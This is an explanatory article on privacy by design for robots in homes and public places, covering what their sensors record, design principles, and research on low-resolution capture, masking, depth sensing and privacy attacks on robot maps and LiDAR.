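# Privacy by design in robots: collecting, transmitting and storing data in homes and public places

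## What robots record and what privacy by design means

Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a system's hardware, software and default settings from the start, instead of adding it after release. Regulators and computer scientists developed the idea in the 1990s with telephone records, booking systems and cash machines in mind. Robots that work around people are a harder case, because they gather personal data just by finding their way across a room. Personal data is information about a person that identifies them or could help to identify them. Many of the people these robots record are bystanders, such as guests, carers and passers-by, who neither own nor operate the robot.

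### One robot, one household

In an invented household, an older woman lives alone with a robot that watches for falls and fetches things such as her glasses, the phone and the post. A carer helps her wash and dress every morning, and a grandchild stays some weekends. Both of the robot's jobs appear in the review *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026), which also covers what each sensor on such a robot can do.

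- The colour camera supports fall detection, and with it the recognition of faces, gestures and activities. In this house it also captures the woman undressed, the carer at work and any letter lying open on the table.
- The depth camera measures how far away each point in view is, which gives a three-dimensional shape in place of a photograph. Posture comes through clearly. Depth maps intrude less than colour images, though constant 3D monitoring still makes people uneasy, and care providers often confine it to beds or doorways.
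- LiDAR, a laser scanner, measures distances accurately by day or night. It yields a floor plan and the outlines of whoever is standing on it, without colour or text.
- The microphone picks up commands, and software can listen for shouts, breaking glass or repeated coughing. It also picks up the woman's phone calls.
- Position data place the robot on a map, often with labels for the furniture and the usual route from her chair to the bathroom. A month of timed positions would show how often she gets up at night.
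- Contact sensors register where something touches the robot and how hard. They reveal least, although a robot that steadied her as she stood up could log how much weight she put on it.

One camera frame shows the woman half dressed, bending down beside the bed to look for a slipper, with the carer behind her. The fall detector returns an uncertain score for this frame.

Several of the robot's programs read the same camera frame, because it must avoid obstacles and track people as well as look for falls. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, divide such robots into four layers, from bottom to top: sensors and motors, system software, decision-making models, and cloud services. They place the privacy-sensitive data flows in the cloud layer, where data from a whole fleet of robots feed shared models. The frame need not reach the cloud. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues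 recommend a local hub, a small computer in the home that analyses the images and sends out only an alert with a time, a severity and a short reason.

In a less careful design, the robot sends the frame over the home network to the maker's cloud as telemetry, the status and sensor data it transmits automatically. A human reviewer looks at the frame and decides whether it shows a fall. The frame then stays in an archive, perhaps because engineers want to reproduce the error or because nobody set a deletion date. Later, the maker adds it to a training set, with the reviewer's label, to improve the next detector. Each step can create another copy and gives more people access to the frame.

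Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe training loops that ask carers or clinicians to label only uncertain or safety-critical events. A maker with its own reviewers has the same reason to be selective, since a model learns little from another picture of an empty hallway. So the images most likely to leave the house are those that show someone who is, or might be, on the floor.

### What a robot adds to a camera or a phone

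Much of this already applies to doorbell cameras and smart speakers. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) describes how such devices record visitors and neighbours, often without their knowledge, while companies write their privacy policies for owners.

A carer can learn where a fixed camera's view ends, but a robot that watches for falls also goes into the bedroom and bathroom. For humanoid robots, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, call for a camera at a height of roughly 1.5 to 1.7 metres, on a neck that turns independently of the body. In the interviews behind *Is it always watching?* (2025), about half of the participants worried about audio and video from a home social robot, but only a few brought up its ability to move, including one who pointed out that it could "move around and map". The participants were judging a robot that the researchers had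 specified, which may explain why so few thought about it following them.

A robot needs its sensors to act safely. People can put a phone away in a drawer, but a robot with its camera covered may be unable to avoid a person's feet and can't see that someone has fallen. *Beyond Tasks* (2026) notes that the same perception that lets a companion robot adapt to a household also increases the amount and sensitivity of the data it collects.

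Liu and colleagues argue that a human-like body leads people to credit a robot with intent and understanding. In Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?*, the security researcher Brittany Postnikoff argues that people are far less on guard with robots than with other digital devices. She points to owners who describe their robot vacuum cleaners as family members, and to a 2017 experiment in which students repeatedly let a robot posing as a delivery machine into a locked dormitory. The experiment is good evidence that people will give a robot physical access, but it is less certain that they will also tell it more than they would type into a phone.

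Some participants in *Is it always watching?* disliked the idea of a robot collecting their data but expected it to happen anyway. Neither trust nor resignation leads people to change a robot's settings, so the designer's defaults will stay in place in most homes.

### Why a secure robot can still violate privacy

Security protects data and machines from unauthorized use. Privacy concerns whether information about people goes only where they could reasonably expect, and only for purposes they could reasonably expect. The Canadian regulator Ann Cavoukian writes in *The 7 Foundational Principles* that "without strong security, there can be no privacy". If a stranger can open a robot's video stream, the maker's other privacy promises do little to protect the people it records.

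Security doesn't guarantee privacy. *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a study of European law, describes information security as "a necessary though insufficient element" of data protection. Suppose the woman's robot encrypts every frame, admits nobody without valid credentials and logs each visit. Without any security breach, an employee with the right permissions can still watch her dress, and the maker can still sell an insurer the record of her walks at night if the terms she accepted allow it.

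Security measures can even reduce privacy. A robot that checks a carer's face before opening the medicine drawer has to store a template of her face, and it has to examine a grandchild's face to tell that he is not the carer.

A robot can breach its user's privacy without sending any data out of the house. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), which deals with robot tutors that give criticism in front of other people, distinguishes what a robot learns about people nearby from what those people learn about its user. A robot that reminds a woman aloud to take her incontinence tablets while her grandchild eats breakfast reveals her condition to the child, and encryption would not prevent this.

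Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed, covers all these cases. It holds that an information flow respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. To describe a flow one names its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information and the terms of transfer, such as confidence, consent or sale. Changing any one of these can turn a proper flow into a violation. Say the carer notices a bruise on the woman's hip:

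| Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information | Terms of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | District nurse | The woman | Bruise on her hip | In confidence, for treatment |
| Carer | Neighbour | The woman | Bruise on her hip | Gossip |
| Robot | Maker's image reviewer | The woman | Photograph of the bruise | A clause in the terms of service |
| Robot | Carer's employer | The carer | Minutes spent in the house | Automatic report |

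Most people would accept the carer telling the nurse but object to the gossip, though the information is the same. Defining privacy as secrecy does not easily explain the difference, since the bruise stopped being a secret when the carer saw it. In the employer's case, the information is about the carer herself, and a device that her client bought to prevent falls is used to track her working hours.

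There is some evidence that people judge robots by the terms on which they transfer data, such as whether the user has approved. *For You, Not for Everyone* cites research on robot-assisted coaching in which participants rated disclosure to a human coach as more appropriate, and reported more trust, when the user had approved it beforehand.

Contextual integrity is a weaker guide where no norm has settled. Home care before robots had no equivalent of the person who reviews images for the robot's maker. Clinicians and residents do have an established relationship, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that clinicians may ask for detailed data while residents prefer strict limits on recording and sharing. The theory helps a designer ask the right questions about such a data flow, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement.

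### From the 1995 report to seven principles

The engineering approach to privacy by design begins with a joint report by the Dutch data protection authority and its counterpart in Ontario. The Dutch volume, Registratiekamer's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (1995), examined which processes in a computer system require the user's identity. It found that identification and authentication, access control and auditing do not, because a pseudonym is enough, while granting privileges and billing sometimes do. One of its examples is a hotel guest who gets into the swimming pool by showing a room key. Designers could therefore record nothing, or nothing that identifies anyone. The volume proposed a component called an identity protector to keep a user's identity separate from their use of the system. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *1995 Annual Report* judged the underlying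 tools, including blind signatures and digital pseudonyms, to be sound and urged their wide adoption.

Part of this scheme also works for robots. The medicine drawer could open for a token that proves its holder is a carer on shift, without revealing a name or face. But the scheme assumes that users present an identity, which the system can then leave unstored. The grandchild presents no identity, but his face is in the picture, and no component can separate who he is from what the camera recorded without altering the picture.

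Cavoukian, a co-author of the 1995 report by her own account, went on to widen the idea. In an early list by Cavoukian, in *Privacy by Design*, privacy-enhancing technologies are only one element, next to things like qualified privacy leadership and attention to the whole life of the data. In 2009, as Ontario's commissioner, she launched the seven principles, as she recalls in an article for Standards University. A year later an international conference of privacy commissioners passed a resolution encouraging organisations to adopt them. Here are the principles, with what each would ask of the woman's robot:

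1. Proactive, not reactive. The maker works out how the fall detector could expose her before selling the first unit.
2. Privacy as the default setting. If she never opens the settings, she still has full protection.
3. Privacy embedded into design. Protection belongs to the architecture, so an optional app does not count.
4. Full functionality, or "positive-sum". She gets fall detection and privacy together.
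5. End-to-end security. Protection lasts from the first frame to its secure destruction, including when her family sells the robot.
6. Visibility and transparency. Independent parties can check that the robot does what the maker promised.
7. Respect for user privacy. Her interests come first, through clear notices, usable options and access to her own data.

The seventh principle is hard to apply to the carer and the grandchild, who aren't users in any ordinary sense, although Cavoukian also writes of "data subjects", which would include them. The fourth is the boldest. Cavoukian calls the view that privacy must give way to security or innovation "both false and misleading", and robots are a fair test of that claim. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a study that put a reminder robot with a camera in family homes. The researchers limited how many photographs it took, prioritised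 analysing images on local hardware, fitted privacy switches and agreed with each family where the robot could go. The sensing still worked, but some participants found the system intrusive, so these measures reduced the trade-off but didn't remove it.

### Too vague to build from?

Engineers objected early that nobody could write code from a list like this. In her 2011 talk *Engineering Privacy by Design*, Claudia Diaz argued that the principles "remain vague" and that engineers should start from data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a stated task needs. Cavoukian's text includes data minimisation as one item under the second principle, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

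Diaz illustrated data minimisation with two systems. An electronic petition hides who the signatories are and shows their votes. A road-toll system needs customers' identities to bill them, so it hides where they drove. The woman's robot resembles the toll system, because its maker knows her name and address from the invoice but doesn't need to know what happens in her bedroom. Minimisation therefore need not mean anonymity, and which data to leave out depends on the purpose. Diaz also warned against checklists that a company can complete to show compliance while the risks remain.

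Privacy engineering responds to the criticism that privacy by design is vague by turning its aims into technical requirements. *Privacy Design Strategies* (Hoepman, 2012) derives eight strategies from data protection law that can shape a system before anyone writes code. Four apply to the data. A robot that records camera images beside a woman's bed to detect falls would discard each image unless it detects a likely fall (MINIMISE), encrypt the image (HIDE), keep it in the house, away from her billing record (SEPARATE), and replace it with a monthly count of falls (AGGREGATE). The other four apply to the organisation, which would tell the carer that the robot records (INFORM), let the woman control deletion (CONTROL), enforce a policy on which employees may look at the images (ENFORCE), and keep logs to show that employees followed the policy (DEMONSTRATE).

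Hoepman places design patterns, which are reusable solutions, under each strategy, and specific technologies under each pattern. He compares this to bridge-building, where a builder first decides to support the deck from below, then chooses arches, then bricks. "Select before you collect" is a pattern under MINIMISE, and a fall detector that runs on the robot would be one technology for it. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2014), a European report on moving from policy to engineering, adopted all eight strategies.

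Hoepman's strategies improve considerably on the seven principles, but they have gaps that he points out himself. He knew of many patterns for MINIMISE and HIDE but none for SEPARATE or CONTROL, arguably the two that matter most in a house with several people in it. Purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation uses data only for the purpose it collected them for, also needs procedures that no system design can supply. He derived the strategies from laws written with databases in mind. A designer can drop a column from a database, but cannot remove a grandchild from a camera frame in the same way. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation has since made part of privacy by design compulsory in European law, but engineers still face the same problem.

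### Hidden from whom?

Hoepman's HIDE strategy does not specify whom a system should hide data from, and he notes that this depends on the context. Security engineers use the word "adversary" for anyone a design has to guard against, even someone who means no harm, and the woman's robot has several adversaries in this sense.

Outsiders are a familiar threat, such as a burglar who wants the floor plan or a hacker who takes over the camera. Encryption and access checks mainly protect against them. In public places, an outsider might bring their own robot. Postnikoff points out that a company's sticker on the casing is weak evidence that the robot belongs to that company, because anyone can order stickers.

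The maker poses a different problem because it usually holds the encryption keys, sends the software updates and writes the terms. Encrypting the link between robot and cloud does not stop a company from finding new uses for the data it receives. Sometimes it is unclear which company receives the data. In 2019, Postnikoff came across assistance robots at Incheon airport in South Korea that were scanning boarding passes, taking travellers' photographs and collecting email addresses. She found no privacy policy for them on the websites of the airport or of LG, which had developed the robots.

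Designers need to consider the maker's staff and contractors separately from the company itself, because a company with honest intentions can still employ someone who looks through recordings without a work reason. These workers include the reviewers who label images and the remote operators who take control when a robot gets stuck.

The state can often use a legal order to get footage that it could not easily film itself. It can demand any data the robot's maker holds, so the surest protection is for the maker never to receive the data or to be unable to read it.

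Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues observe that in private homes the family often sets up and maintains these systems, and that the older person is not always the one who uses the interface. The woman's daughter may hold the account and password, which let her look in from her office at any hour with full permissions. The carer has no account, and both the woman and her daughter can watch the carer work.

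## Capturing less data at the sensor

A woman's daughter, a reviewer at the robot's manufacturer or a court can see a picture of the woman in her bedroom only if the robot took one. Data minimisation means collecting only what the task needs, so it starts at the sensor. People often confuse it with anonymisation and access control, which apply only after data has been captured.

Anonymisation removes identity from data after a device has captured them. The robot might photograph the woman in full detail, then find her face and paint over it before saving the file. A neighbour could still recognise her by the wallpaper and the walking frame, and the full picture stays in the robot's memory until the software has finished. Access control leaves the picture whole and limits who may open it, so it fails when someone steals the daughter's password or the maker changes the access rules. If the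 robot never records the woman's face, a thief can't steal an image of it, but a doctor can't use one to see how she hit her head either.

The detail a robot needs to capture depends on its task. A fall detector needs posture but not eye colour or the text of a letter, while finding a pair of glasses on a patterned carpet takes much more detail. Methods for capturing less differ in how much information they keep for the task, and in whether a full-detail picture exists, even briefly, before the protection applies.

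### Fewer pixels

A colour camera divides its view into a grid and stores one colour for each cell. A 384 × 384 picture has 147,456 cells, while a 16 × 16 picture has 256. A face usually covers only a few cells in the smaller picture.

People seem to like the idea of capturing less data at the sensor. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 online survey in which 66% of 62 participants would not let a robot scan everything clearly in their private spaces. Shown the same scene as a colour photograph, a depth image and a map of labelled regions ("floor", "chair"), 77% picked the photograph as the one that could violate their privacy. Participants also preferred a camera that captures little detail to software that blurs a sharp picture afterwards. Most thought a resolution of 32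 × 32 pixels or lower was acceptable for a face or an identity card. When asked which resolution would *ensure* privacy, they most often chose 16 × 16, though fewer than 30% did so.

In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*, the same researchers, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2025), tested whether a robot can find its way using 16 × 16 pictures. They trained two neural networks together, one to enlarge the picture and the other to label its regions. When networks trained on sharp pictures were given tiny ones, their score for overlap with the correct regions, where 1 is perfect, fell from about 0.42 to between 0.04 and 0.07. The jointly trained pair reached 0.31. It did so by sacrificing the visual quality of the enlarged pictures, because a network trained for realism adds plausible details that were never there, and these cause labelling errors.

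They then put the system on a wheeled robot and sent it to find a sofa, a chair, a table or a painting. The robot turned on the spot, taking a picture every 36 degrees, until it found the target. It then moved closer in steps of 20 centimetres until the object filled 40% of the view. Four targets, two starting points and five attempts at each combination gave every method 40 runs. The robot succeeded in 34 runs (85.0%) with 16 × 16 pictures and in 37 (92.5%) with full-resolution ones, a difference that another 40 runs could easily widen or close. Two rival methods for tiny pictures succeeded in 62.5% and 65.0% of runs.

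The privacy half of the experiment is weaker. Huang and colleagues collected 130 pictures, each showing a face, a debit card, a passport or a private chat, and had an AI model judge whether the private content was readable. The model found no readable private content at 16 × 16, but found some in about a third of the pictures at 32 × 32. It also found none in 27% of the full-resolution pictures, so either some of the content was already illegible or the model missed it. When asked only whether private information was present, the model answered yes for about half of the 16 × 16 pictures, sometimes because it recognised the outline of a card. The researchers don't claim a formal guarantee.

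The experiment shows that 256 pixels can be enough for navigation, but the robot's ordinary camera took sharp pictures that software then shrank. In a product, shrinking pictures in software would protect privacy less reliably than a low-resolution sensor, because the maker could stop the shrinking with an update but could not add pixels to the sensor that way.

A single fixed resolution may not suit people at every distance. In a second study, Huang and colleagues showed 149 people stills from real robot runs past faces, passports, credit cards and chat windows, with each scene at several resolutions and from three distances. At more than 3 metres, participants usually judged that a picture of 32 × 32 pixels or less contained no private information. At about a metre the threshold dropped to 16 × 16, and at under half a metre the answers moved towards 16 × 16 and 8 × 8. The odds of choosing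 a stricter threshold were more than seven times higher at the closest distance than at the farthest. Huang and colleagues propose that a robot lower its resolution as it approaches, on a schedule that the user sets.

This works for a robot that is passing by, but a robot that fetches medicine must read the label from 30 centimetres away. It would have to sharpen its view, perhaps only for the small patch around its gripper, just when people want it most blurred. The participants in both studies were in their twenties on average and judged still pictures on a screen. An 80-year-old with a robot beside her bed might answer differently.

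### Masking faces and objects

Masking keeps the sharp camera but hides selected things in the picture. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this on live video. The user writes a rule, such as "if a person is in view, no face may be visible". For a robot in a private home, the researchers' rule hid all people, laptops and medication.

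For each frame, a detection model looks for the listed objects and attaches a confidence score to each. Such models are often overconfident, so the system corrects the scores with conformal prediction. This statistical method compares a model's scores with labelled examples and turns them into a lower bound on the chance that a detection is right. From these bounds the system calculates the chance that the frame obeys the rule, *p*, and multiplies it by the running figure for the video so far:

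guarantee after frame *k* = guarantee after frame *k* − 1 × *p*

If the result is below a threshold the user has chosen, the system blurs or blacks out objects and calculates again before releasing the frame.

In the worked example, a guarantee of 0.8 is multiplied by a new frame's bound of 0.7 to give 0.56. Every frame with a bound below 1 lowers the guarantee, which is a problem for a robot that runs all day. To stay above 0.8 for 1,000 frames, which is less than three minutes at six frames a second, the average frame would need a bound of about 0.9998. In the home demonstration, the final figure was 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.80. Read literally, this allows up to a 19% chance that something on the list was visible at some point. The bound also holds only if the labelled examples resemble what the robot will meet, and a dim bedroom may contain scenes that nobody labelled.

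The system performed better in tests than its guarantee. On videos of 10 to 200 frames, it hid on average 97% of what it should have hidden, and it did no worse on longer videos. The average was 94% with more complicated rules, and it stayed above 80% on pictures from car dashboards. But Choi and colleagues assembled these videos from unrelated still photographs. In real footage a person stays in view for many frames, so a detector that misses someone in one frame may well miss them in the next. Even a 97% average is poor if what the system fails to hide includes the carer helping the woman out of the bath.

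Masking did little harm to the robot's work in the trials. A ground robot behaved the same on its driving tasks with the system on or off, and still stopped for pedestrians whose faces it had hidden. When a rule covered five or more kinds of object, however, the blurred areas began to cover other things the robot needed to see. Processing one kind of object took 159 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor and 69 on a graphics chip, and detection time grows in proportion to the number of kinds. The home rule, which covers three kinds, would therefore run at about two frames a second without a graphics chip.

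The greater weakness is that masking depends on a list of things to hide. If the list covers faces and laptops, the video will still show a packet of incontinence pads, unless the robot's software can judge for itself what is sensitive. The camera also captures everything before the robot applies the mask, so masking on the robot protects against people who receive the video, including any remote operator, but not against someone who has broken into the robot.

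### Depth in place of colour

A depth camera or LiDAR captures a letter on a table as a flat rectangle, without the writing. Much of a room also consists of flat rectangles, so a robot that senses only depth can confuse a table with other furniture.

Huang, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB*, combined a 640 × 480 depth image with a colour image of only 16 × 12. The depth image gives precise shapes, and the colour image adds rough hints such as "brown" or "white". On a standard set of indoor scenes, the combination scored 72.2 out of 100 for labelling regions correctly, compared with 71.2 for a strong existing method using full colour and depth, and 68.4 for depth alone. On rooms from a different collection, which neither system had trained on, the combination fell to 41.2 and the full-colour method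 only to 50.6. The second comparison is the more useful one for planning a home robot, because the robot will work in rooms it did not train on.

To test what private information the images revealed, the researchers took 80 pictures of credit cards, passports, private chats and faces. Text-recognition software read 331 of 384 pieces of text exactly from the full-colour images and none from the depth or tiny colour images. An AI model asked for hair colour, eye colour and whether the person wore glasses was right 95.0% of the time with full colour and never with the reduced images. When the researchers enlarged the tiny colour image using the depth image, the model was right 10.5% of the time. It scored 9.9% when they paired a person's depth image with someone else's colour image, so the enlargement had recovered almost nothing about the individual.

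These are good results for paper and screens, but the woman also worries about being seen undressed, and the test did not cover bodies. A 640 × 480 depth image shows the shape of a body in some detail. In a house that three people use, height and posture would probably be enough to identify which of them it is. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depth offers may vary with the quality of the sensor and how much geometric detail it keeps. A coarse depth image is therefore a better choice for her bathroom than a fine one, and the lack of colour does not justify buying the best sensor available.

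To test whether these inputs were useful, Huang and colleagues had a real robot build a labelled map from them and use it to approach furniture. The robot located five of six objects, missing one of two chairs, and proposed two destinations that did not exist. The team again made the tiny colour image by shrinking a normal one in software. They say they plan to validate the method on dedicated low-resolution hardware.

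### From video to events

On-device processing means analysing sensor data on the robot itself, so the raw recording need not leave it. For example, a fall detector's camera can write each frame into memory, and a model then estimates the positions of the head, hips and feet. A second program follows these positions over several seconds. If a standing person is suddenly on the floor and doesn't get up, the robot sends "fall detected, bedroom, 03:12". Each new frame overwrites the last, so no video remains for anyone to request.

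Processing data locally is good for both privacy and safety. A fall detector that relies on the cloud stops working when the broadband fails. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend keeping core functions running locally when the network is down, and storing summaries instead of raw data.

Capturing less data makes it harder for the person who receives an alert to check it. A daughter woken by a fall alert at three in the morning will want to see whether her mother is really on the floor, and a maker that gets enough complaints about false alarms will be tempted to attach a photograph. A coarse depth outline of the last few seconds would let her check while revealing much less. Even without images, a year of "fall detected" and "up at night" messages amounts to a medical record, and an eavesdropper can learn something from the timing of the messages when they are encrypted.

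Many robots can't do all their analysis on board, and send some pictures to a larger model elsewhere. In *Designing Robots for Families*, a small computer in the home ran a quick object detector on each picture the reminder robot took, and uploaded the picture to a commercial cloud model only if the detector found something relevant. For example, if a family wanted the robot to suggest that two children do their homework separately, the robot would drive to the dining table and take a picture. If the detector found two people, the cloud model would check whether they were children doing homework. This screening keeps pictures of empty rooms at home, but by design it uploads pictures with people in them, and for these families that mostly meant children. Counting uploaded images would therefore overstate how well the filter protects privacy.

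### Keeping out and turning away

A robot can also capture less data by staying out of certain rooms. The user marks a no-go room on the robot's map, and the route planner treats it like a wall. This is simple and easy to check, since a person can see whether the robot is in the bedroom. However, the robot can get its own position wrong, and its camera can still see into a room from the hallway if the door is open.

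Privacy-aware route planning is more flexible. A planner normally scores each square of the map and picks the route with the lowest total, and a privacy cost map adds a penalty to squares in private areas. Suppose an ordinary square scores 1 and a square next to the bed scores 20. A route of ten squares, four of them beside the bed, totals 6 + 80 = 86, so the robot takes a detour of thirty ordinary squares through the hallway instead. If a laundry basket blocks the hallway, the robot goes past the bed. Whoever sets the penalty decides how far the robot will detour to protect the woman's privacy. When the robot has to pass the bed, it can still point its camera at the floor or away from the bed.

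Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, combine these techniques in a framework called SPINE (Secure Privacy Integration in Next-generation Embodied AI). They argue that protecting one stage of a robot's operation is not enough, because information removed at one stage can reappear at another. For example, a robot may blur a person's face in its video but still keep a log of movements that identifies them. SPINE therefore sets one privacy level for the whole robot, based on the most sensitive thing that any stage encounters.

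| Level | Example | Camera | Route | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, public | Park | Full colour and depth; cloud models allowed | Shortest path | Logs with sensor data, kept for debugging |
| L2, internal | Office corridor | Faces and number plates masked; depth unchanged | Planned on the masked map | Logs without identifying features |
| L3, confidential | Private office | Narrower view; irrelevant background blocked out | Detours around private areas | Encrypted, kept only for the session |
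| L4, restricted | Bathroom, bedroom | Off, or replaced by LiDAR or sparse depth | No unnecessary movement; sensors turned away from beds | Held in memory only, then wiped |

The levels depend heavily on place. A park gets almost no protection, although nearly everyone a robot meets there is a bystander. A living room counts as L2 in the demonstration, but a carer may change a dressing there. The rule about the most sensitive stage could cover this case if the robot recognises what is happening.

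To measure what privacy costs, Fan and colleagues took an existing navigation program that follows written directions through simulated buildings, and pixelated its colour input. The strength of the pixelation, *K*, ran from 1 (none) to 32. They recorded the success rate and a measure of path efficiency called SPL, success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that always arrives by the shortest route scores 1.

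| *K* | Success, familiar buildings | Success, unseen buildings | SPL, familiar buildings | SPL, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.587 | 0.541 | 0.495 |
| 8 | 0.460 | 0.360 | 0.340 | 0.270 |
| 16 | 0.396 | 0.377 | 0.257 | 0.258 |
| 32 | 0.392 | 0.340 | 0.258 | 0.237 |

In familiar buildings, pixelation at *K* = 8 cut success from 0.66 to 0.46 and path efficiency from 0.60 to 0.34. Most of the loss occurs between *K* = 4 and *K* = 8, and performance has little further to fall beyond *K* = 16. This suggests that designers look for the level of pixelation at which performance starts to drop sharply and stay below it.

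Fan and colleagues take the figures to support two ideas: that success falls less than efficiency because the robot still has written directions to its goal, and that without visual landmarks the planner falls back on something like random search. The first idea is plausible, but the successful runs don't look much like random search. Their average efficiency, which is SPL divided by the success rate, drops from about 0.91 to 0.74 in familiar buildings, so robots that reached the goal were still taking fairly direct routes. The failed runs may hide some wandering.

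Unexpectedly, mild pixelation raised success in unseen buildings from 0.510 to 0.587 and efficiency from 0.430 to 0.495. The researchers don't explain why. The program may have learned to rely on fine textures in its training buildings that didn't help in new ones, and pixelation may have removed them. The score without pixelation may also have been low for some unrelated reason. The researchers report one figure per setting, with no measure of how much it would vary if they repeated the test, so the results don't show which explanation is right or establish that mild pixelation improves robot navigation.

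A bigger gap, which Fan and colleagues admit, is that *K* "does not claim to fully measure privacy preservation". The experiment shows how much each step of pixelation harms navigation but not how much it improves privacy. A passport might still be legible at *K* = 4, or it might already be illegible, in which case further pixelation would be unnecessary. They also don't mention retraining the navigation program on pixelated input. The 16 × 16 experiments suggest that retraining matters a great deal, since the same tiny pictures were almost useless to a network that hadn't trained on them and quite usable to one that had. The steep fall in navigation performance at *K* = 8 may partly reflect the program's lack of training on such images, and a robot designed for low resolution from the start could do much better.

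The researchers also ran a real wheeled robot in a four-by-four-metre test area divided into "rooms". It drove from the living room to the kitchen as usual, had to pixelate its images or tilt its camera down before entering the study, and refused to enter the bedroom. They give no success rates for this part, so it shows only that a robot can follow such rules. The bedroom ban also fits poorly with the framework, which lists fall detection in a bedroom as a typical L4 task. A robot that enters with its camera off and its LiDAR on could help an older person who gets up at night and falls beside the bed, but the demonstration did not include this L4 mode.

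### "The image is blurred, so the person is protected"

Makers could offer any of these methods with a reassurance of this kind. The conclusion needs several premises, and each can fail separately.

Low-resolution capture protects privacy only to the extent that nobody can reverse the blur. In 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues, an AI judge found nothing readable in 16 × 16 pictures, even after a neural network had enlarged them. At 32 × 32, the resolution most survey participants thought acceptable, enlargement raised the share of pictures with readable private content from a third to about half. Software can therefore recover some of what the blur removed at that resolution. The experiments tested one picture at a time, but a robot driving through a room takes hundreds of pictures of the same desk from slightly different angles, and software that combines them might recover more than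 any single picture contains.

Many robots and phones that navigate by camera also store a map, so the images are not always the only record of the room. The devices build the map by structure from motion, in which software finds the same distinctive points, such as the corner of a picture frame, in many photographs and works out where each lies in three dimensions. With each point it stores a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the small patch of image around it, so that the device can recognise the point later. The maker can then delete the photographs and say that it keeps only a cloud of dots.

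Pittaluga, Koppal and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions*, turned such dots back into pictures. They projected the stored points onto a flat image as seen from a chosen viewpoint. One neural network removed the points that a wall or a piece of furniture would have hidden, another produced a rough colour picture from the rest, and a third sharpened it. They trained the networks on more than 700 reconstructed scenes. The pictures were detailed enough to recognise the room and what was in it, and could show it from positions where no camera had been. The attack worked even when the map held no colours. Storing fewer points gives only limited protection. In a related test, discarding four fifths of the image features lowered the similarity to the original only from 0.52 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is identical.

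At about the same time, as Pittaluga and colleagues note, Speciale and colleagues proposed a map that defeats this attack by disguising its geometry. The map replaces each point with a line that runs through it in a random direction. The line does not reveal where on it the point was, but a device can still work out its own position by matching what it sees to the lines. In 2021 Chelani, Kahl and Sattler found a way around this defence. Points in a real room bunch together on surfaces, so the lines through neighbouring points tend to pass closest to each other near the original points. An attacker can use these near-crossings to estimate where the points were, and then reconstruct the pictures approximately. Line maps made the attack harder, but they still contained most of the geometry they were meant to hide.

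A maker should therefore protect a visual map as carefully as the photographs behind it. The plain floor plan made by a LiDAR vacuum cleaner has no descriptors, so this attack can't rebuild a picture from it. The plan can still reveal a lot, particularly if the robot labels what it finds. For example, a hoist over the bed and a commode beside it suggest that the person who sleeps there has limited mobility.

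The reassurance also holds only if no other sensor picks up what the camera leaves out. In *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner*, Sami, Dai and colleagues (2020) showed that a LiDAR can serve as a crude microphone. Sound makes nearby objects vibrate slightly, which changes how much laser light they reflect. A vacuum cleaner's LiDAR normally turns about five times a second and measures any one spot once per turn, which is far too seldom to capture sound. The researchers took control of a Xiaomi vacuum cleaner and stopped the rotation, which gave them 1,800 measurements a second from a single spot on an object such as a rubbish bin.

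Intelligible speech needs about 5,000 samples a second, so the researchers could not listen in directly. Instead they trained a neural network to sort the signals into known categories. It identified spoken digits with about 91% accuracy, and a similar comparison matched short pieces of television music with about 90%. Spoken digits can reveal card numbers, and the opening music of a news programme can hint at the viewer's politics. The attacker already had to control the robot and, for the digits, to have recordings of the victim to train on. The sound came from a loudspeaker with a suitable object within a few metres. The attack was an unlikely threat to an ordinary household in 2020, but it showed that a robot without a microphone can still pick up sound. A maker can make this attack much harder by building the LiDAR so that its laser switches off whenever it stops turning.

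Last, the argument relies on the assumption that a robot's movement data are harmless if its pictures are. Fan and colleagues give the example of a robot that anonymises every face but still reveals Parkinson's disease, because its planning logs record the frequent, precise movements it makes to fetch medication for tremor. Someone could see from the log that the gripper goes to the same drawer at the same hours each day, identify the drawer on the map, and compare the times with a prescription schedule. But Fan and colleagues did not test whether anyone could make the diagnosis from real logs or how often it would be wrong, and many people without Parkinson's also take pills four times a day.

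There is firmer evidence that movements alone can reveal a task. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes an attack in which Shah and colleagues recorded a robot's motor sounds with a nearby smartphone. They used the recording to identify individual movements and reconstruct the robot's workflow, which may be confidential in a factory or an operating theatre. A robot's own log is much cleaner than a recording of its motors, so an insider who can read the log should be able to reconstruct the workflow at least as well.

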